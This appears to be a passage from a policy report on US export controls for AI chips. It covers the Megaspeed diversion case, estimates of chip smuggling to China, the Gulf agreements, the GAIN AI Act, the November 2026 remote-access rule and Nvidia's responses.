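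- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse by default. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out.

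Megaspeed is still only alleged to have sent chips to China. Prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore questioned the former chief executive and released her for lack of grounds to prosecute, but is still investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law. Megaspeed says it obeys export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

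Even if Megaspeed is innocent, the timeline is awkward for Nvidia, which stopped the sales only after investigators had asked for its records and at least five months after Commerce became suspicious. According to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026), Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee export controls on 17 November 2026, and the compliance and security teams report directly to it. Huang had resigned the week before, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

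Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in Singapore could not have bought chips on this scale without US review. Two billion dollars is about fifty times what one company could have bought in a year under the small-order exception. But the rule would not have alerted officials to Megaspeed, because Commerce was already investigating the company in 2024, before BIS issued the rule. It also would not have covered anything Megaspeed bought before May 2025, when companies were due to start complying.

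### How many chips reach China?

Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. The weight makes smuggling harder, but his claim was wrong. That October, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, over chips that two of its departments valued at billions of dollars. These are mostly allegations, but the amounts are far too large to dismiss as minor smuggling.

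The most careful public estimate from 2025 is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report by Grunewald and Fist for the Washington think tank CNAS. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence was indirect, such as press reports and Chinese resale listings. The median is nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country.

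Individual cases are much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that in one 2026 case, a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, the case involved about 7,300 chips, or 5% of the median estimate for 2024.

### Do hyperscalers have a better record?

Hyperscalers appear to pose less of a smuggling risk than smaller operators. The known cases mostly involve shell companies, resellers and little-known operators. Hyperscalers run their own data centres and would put a huge business at risk by letting chips be smuggled.

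The hyperscalers' record on renting out chips is less reassuring. Reuters found in August 2024 that Chinese universities and research institutes had gone through intermediaries to use advanced chips on Amazon's cloud that they could not import. Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an account with access to A100s and H100s. Amazon had not broken any rule, because US controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. Until BIS moved to close that gap with its November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could lawfully go to a hyperscaler or a smaller cloud company abroad and rent chips that they could not lawfully buy.

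Rented chips are still easier to control than smuggled ones. The cloud company can check who its customer is, watch for very large training runs and end the contract, whereas nobody can recover a smuggled server from an unknown warehouse in China. But a developer that trains a model on rented chips can download the weights and keep them after the contract ends.

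## How have chipmakers responded to approved-buyer channels since May 2025?

After dropping the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the US government still sought to influence which foreign data centres received American chips. It negotiated deals with Gulf states, drafted and withdrew a worldwide licensing scheme, and in November 2026 issued a rule that, in five countries, treats American buyers more leniently than other buyers. Meanwhile, Congress debated a bill to give American firms first claim on chips. Nvidia strongly opposed the bill but welcomed the Gulf deals, even though the Emirati one set aside most of the chips for American companies.

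### Relief in May 2025

On 7 May 2025, six days before BIS's formal announcement, the Commerce Department said it would replace the rule. Nvidia said that with the rule gone, America had "a once-in-a-generation opportunity to lead the next industrial revolution". Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, told a Senate committee on 8 May that buyers who could not get American technology would adopt something else, which would improve with use. In Taipei two weeks later, Huang said the rule's basic assumptions had proved flawed.

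A company in Poland or Malaysia could keep buying without a licence, but the older licence requirement for the Gulf still applied. The Diffusion Rule also stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity about the parts of the rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into law. As late as May 2026, BIS had to confirm that exporters still needed a licence to ship advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

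### The Gulf agreements

Because Gulf buyers still needed licences, their governments negotiated with Washington directly. In mid-May 2025 President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Huang joined him.

Under the Emirati agreement, the local company G42 would build a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that the preliminary terms allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region. The Emirates also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

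Saudi Arabia's main buyer was Humain, an AI company that the country's sovereign wealth fund had just set up. Nvidia said Humain would buy several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. AMD announced a $10 billion project with Humain. Humain could therefore own chips on a large scale, although it later also agreed to host American firms, including Elon Musk's xAI.

The licences came slowly, and American companies were among the first to receive them. Microsoft said it received new licences for the Emirates in September 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that the delays were frustrating Huang. In November Commerce authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit is about 2.7 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country through 2027 under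 its basic cap, but less than half of what one National VEU could have held by then.

An agreement that gives American companies four out of every five chips favours them more openly than the Diffusion Rule did. Nvidia and AMD still had good commercial reasons to accept it. The agreements opened a largely closed market, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have put new limits on markets where chipmakers could already sell.

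### The GAIN AI Act

Chipmakers and hyperscalers divided much more sharply over the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its annual defence bill in October 2025. The act would have required chipmakers to certify that American customers had the first chance to buy advanced chips before shipping any to China or another country under a US arms embargo. It would also have let "trusted" American companies that met security and ownership standards send chips to their own data centres in most other countries without individual licences, which would have been particularly useful in the Gulf.

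Nvidia said the bill was an attempt "to solve a problem that does not exist", because the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. It also described the bill as a revival of the Diffusion Rule, which it called "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction". Huang said in December 2025 that the bill would harm the United States even more than the Diffusion Rule.

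The reports that Amazon and Microsoft took the other side are credible, though the evidence is stronger for Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft had publicly endorsed the bill, while Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that it was in favour. Microsoft had opposed the Diffusion Rule's caps earlier that year, and both positions fit its interests fairly closely. The caps would have limited its foreign data centres, while the bill would have made those centres easier to supply and given Microsoft higher priority for scarce chips.

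The bill threatened Nvidia's sales to China and would have strengthened the bargaining position of its largest customers, some of which also make competing chips. Nvidia's opposition therefore does not prove that it objected specifically to the exemption for trusted companies. Congress left the bill out of the final defence legislation in December.

### Promotion and a withdrawn draft

The chip industry found the American AI Exports Program much easier to support. President Trump ordered the program in July 2025, and the Semiconductor Industry Association backed it when Commerce launched it in October. Under the program, groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government helps selected groups with financing and diplomacy.

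The programme selects sellers rather than buyers, and it does not replace export licences. Each group has to explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. The owner could be a local company, as Nvidia's idea of sovereign AI requires, or an American hyperscaler. The association could support the programme without taking a side on who should own the data centres.

A few months later, BIS's parent department was working on something far more restrictive. According to Reuters and Bloomberg reports in early March 2026, Commerce had drafted a rule that would require licences for nearly all exports of AI chips, including those to close allies. The draft set out different treatment by size:

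- Orders of up to about 1,000 GB300s would get a simpler review.
- Larger orders would need clearance in advance.
- For 200,000 or more, the buyer's government would have to become involved, with investment in American AI or security guarantees as a condition.

The investment demand resembled the Emirati agreement. Commerce said it was discussing how to formalise its approach in the Middle East and would not return to the Diffusion Rule, which it called burdensome and overreaching.

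The draft's top threshold was about fifteen times the Diffusion Rule's basic country cap, which left far more room for large foreign projects. But it gave officials a say over sales to Germany and Japan, whose companies the Diffusion Rule had exempted from licences. Chipmakers had no fixed caps to plan around, and foreign buyers could not know in advance how much American investment would be enough. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026.

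### The November 2026 rule

Eight months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a narrower rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. It kept the exception for manufacturing chips, which chipmakers needed for their supply chains. It also added new controls on renting computing power to Chinese companies and on shipping chips to five countries.

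**Renting to Chinese companies.** BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Using the H100's figure of 15,800 TPP, the threshold works out as follows:

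12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Only about 200 of the newer GB300s would reach the same total. A Chinese university renting a few chips for an experiment stays well below this limit, but a company training a leading model does not. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that share work and data.

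The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a Malaysian operator buys them for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the operator itself needs a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, without presuming refusal.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses social media posts. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, could therefore rent chips to recommend videos, but could need a licence to train a large language model on the same chips. An operator may find it hard to tell which one a customer is doing.

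Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. The government can add other countries. Exporters do not need a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and they file the required reports.

This exclusion differs in several ways from the Diffusion Rule's Universal VEU status:

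| | Universal VEU, January 2025 | Exclusion, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Vetted companies from the US and 18 allies | Companies with a US headquarters or parent |
| Where it applies | Everywhere outside the embargoed countries | The five newly controlled countries |
| Approval in advance | Yes, from BIS | No |
| Limit on a company's share in one country | 7% of its computing power | None |
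| Main continuing duty | Security standards and reports by the buyer | Reports by the exporter |

The exclusion favours hyperscalers because Microsoft, Amazon and Google are American and are building in Southeast Asia, although BIS does not vet buyers or give them a special status as it would under a VEU scheme. Microsoft can keep ordering chips for Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence it may never get. The rule now disadvantages the kind of local owner that Huang has encouraged, such as the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, which announced a $4.3 billion AI project with Nvidia in 2023.

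The new exclusion treats a small American cloud company the same as Microsoft, which resolves much of the association's 2025 complaint on behalf of smaller American providers. The disadvantage now falls on foreign companies, including those from close allies. For example, a Japanese firm building in Thailand could have applied for Universal VEU status but cannot use the new exclusion.

As a security measure, the exclusion relies heavily on nationality. A shell company with an American address has far less to lose from smuggling than a hyperscaler, and Hao Global, which pleaded guilty in 2025, was a Texas company. In *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) suspect that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips. They also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

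### Does the 2024 VEU programme survive?

The October 2024 programme for data centres would be the obvious alternative for a local operator in one of the five countries, but its legal position is unclear because the Diffusion Rule replaced it with Universal and National VEU status. In November 2026 BIS said it was reversing the "other regulatory changes" made by the Diffusion Rule, and it amended the part of the regulations containing the VEU programme. Both actions suggest that the 2024 version has returned. But BIS does not mention the programme in its summary of the rule, and Morrison Foerster does not list it among the provisions that BIS chose to keep. An operator in Malaysia or Brazil would need confirmation from BIS before relying on it.

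### Nvidia stops shipments

Nvidia's first known response was to hold back servers. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Financial Times sources cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Nvidia declined to comment. The sources said Nvidia was still working out how to comply, so the stoppage may be temporary.

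The problem is more urgent for cloud companies already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold, which have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. One executive complained of "no guidance on execution" as the deadline approached. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, had planned to serve ByteDance. Two sources said that some banks have stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project and that ByteDance may abandon it.

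AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure dates from barely two weeks after the rule took effect and combines lost contracts with some that may still go ahead. It measures cloud business rather than chip sales. Even if all of it were lost Nvidia revenue, it would equal about 12% of the company's data-centre sales in a single quarter. Nvidia can absorb such a loss much more easily than a regional cloud company with one big Chinese customer and a loan to repay.

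Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary recorded $104 billion in revenue in 2025, but TechSpot notes that this includes some of its business in Taiwan and China, so it is a poor measure of what the rule could cost Nvidia in Singapore.

### What changed in Nvidia's position

Nvidia and AMD have supported channels that let them sell to approved buyers. In May 2025, as the Commerce Department moved to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, both companies announced deals to supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. In November, the department authorized Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. When President Trump said in December that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent, Nvidia praised the decision and said that sales to commercial customers vetted by the department struck "a thoughtful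 balance."

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its remote access rule three days after Huang resigned. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that his departure had heightened concern about China renting Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea behind it, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation.

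The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after hearing from senior government officials. The board had a new export-control committee, and Nvidia said it was looking for its first chief compliance officer. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump had publicly called for Huang's return but had also told the company to continue its internal investigation into export compliance. This leaves Nvidia little room to campaign against the administration's newest export rule.

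Huang has since changed his tone more than his argument. His written statement to two House committees on 1 December still opposed tighter chip controls, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, but that the government sets policy and Nvidia must "comply fully". He also said America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. That comes close to the aim of the GAIN AI Act, although Nvidia had fought the bill.

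Huang abandoned his May 2025 position on smuggling. He told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he said that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share information with the government.

Chipmakers can still press BIS to change the rule, which is open for comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to matter to industry. The firm also thinks some of BIS's claims about past rentals to Chinese companies are open to legal challenge. Foreign cloud companies have the most immediate reason to challenge those claims, but Nvidia also has an interest because it sold many of them their chips and wants to sell them more.
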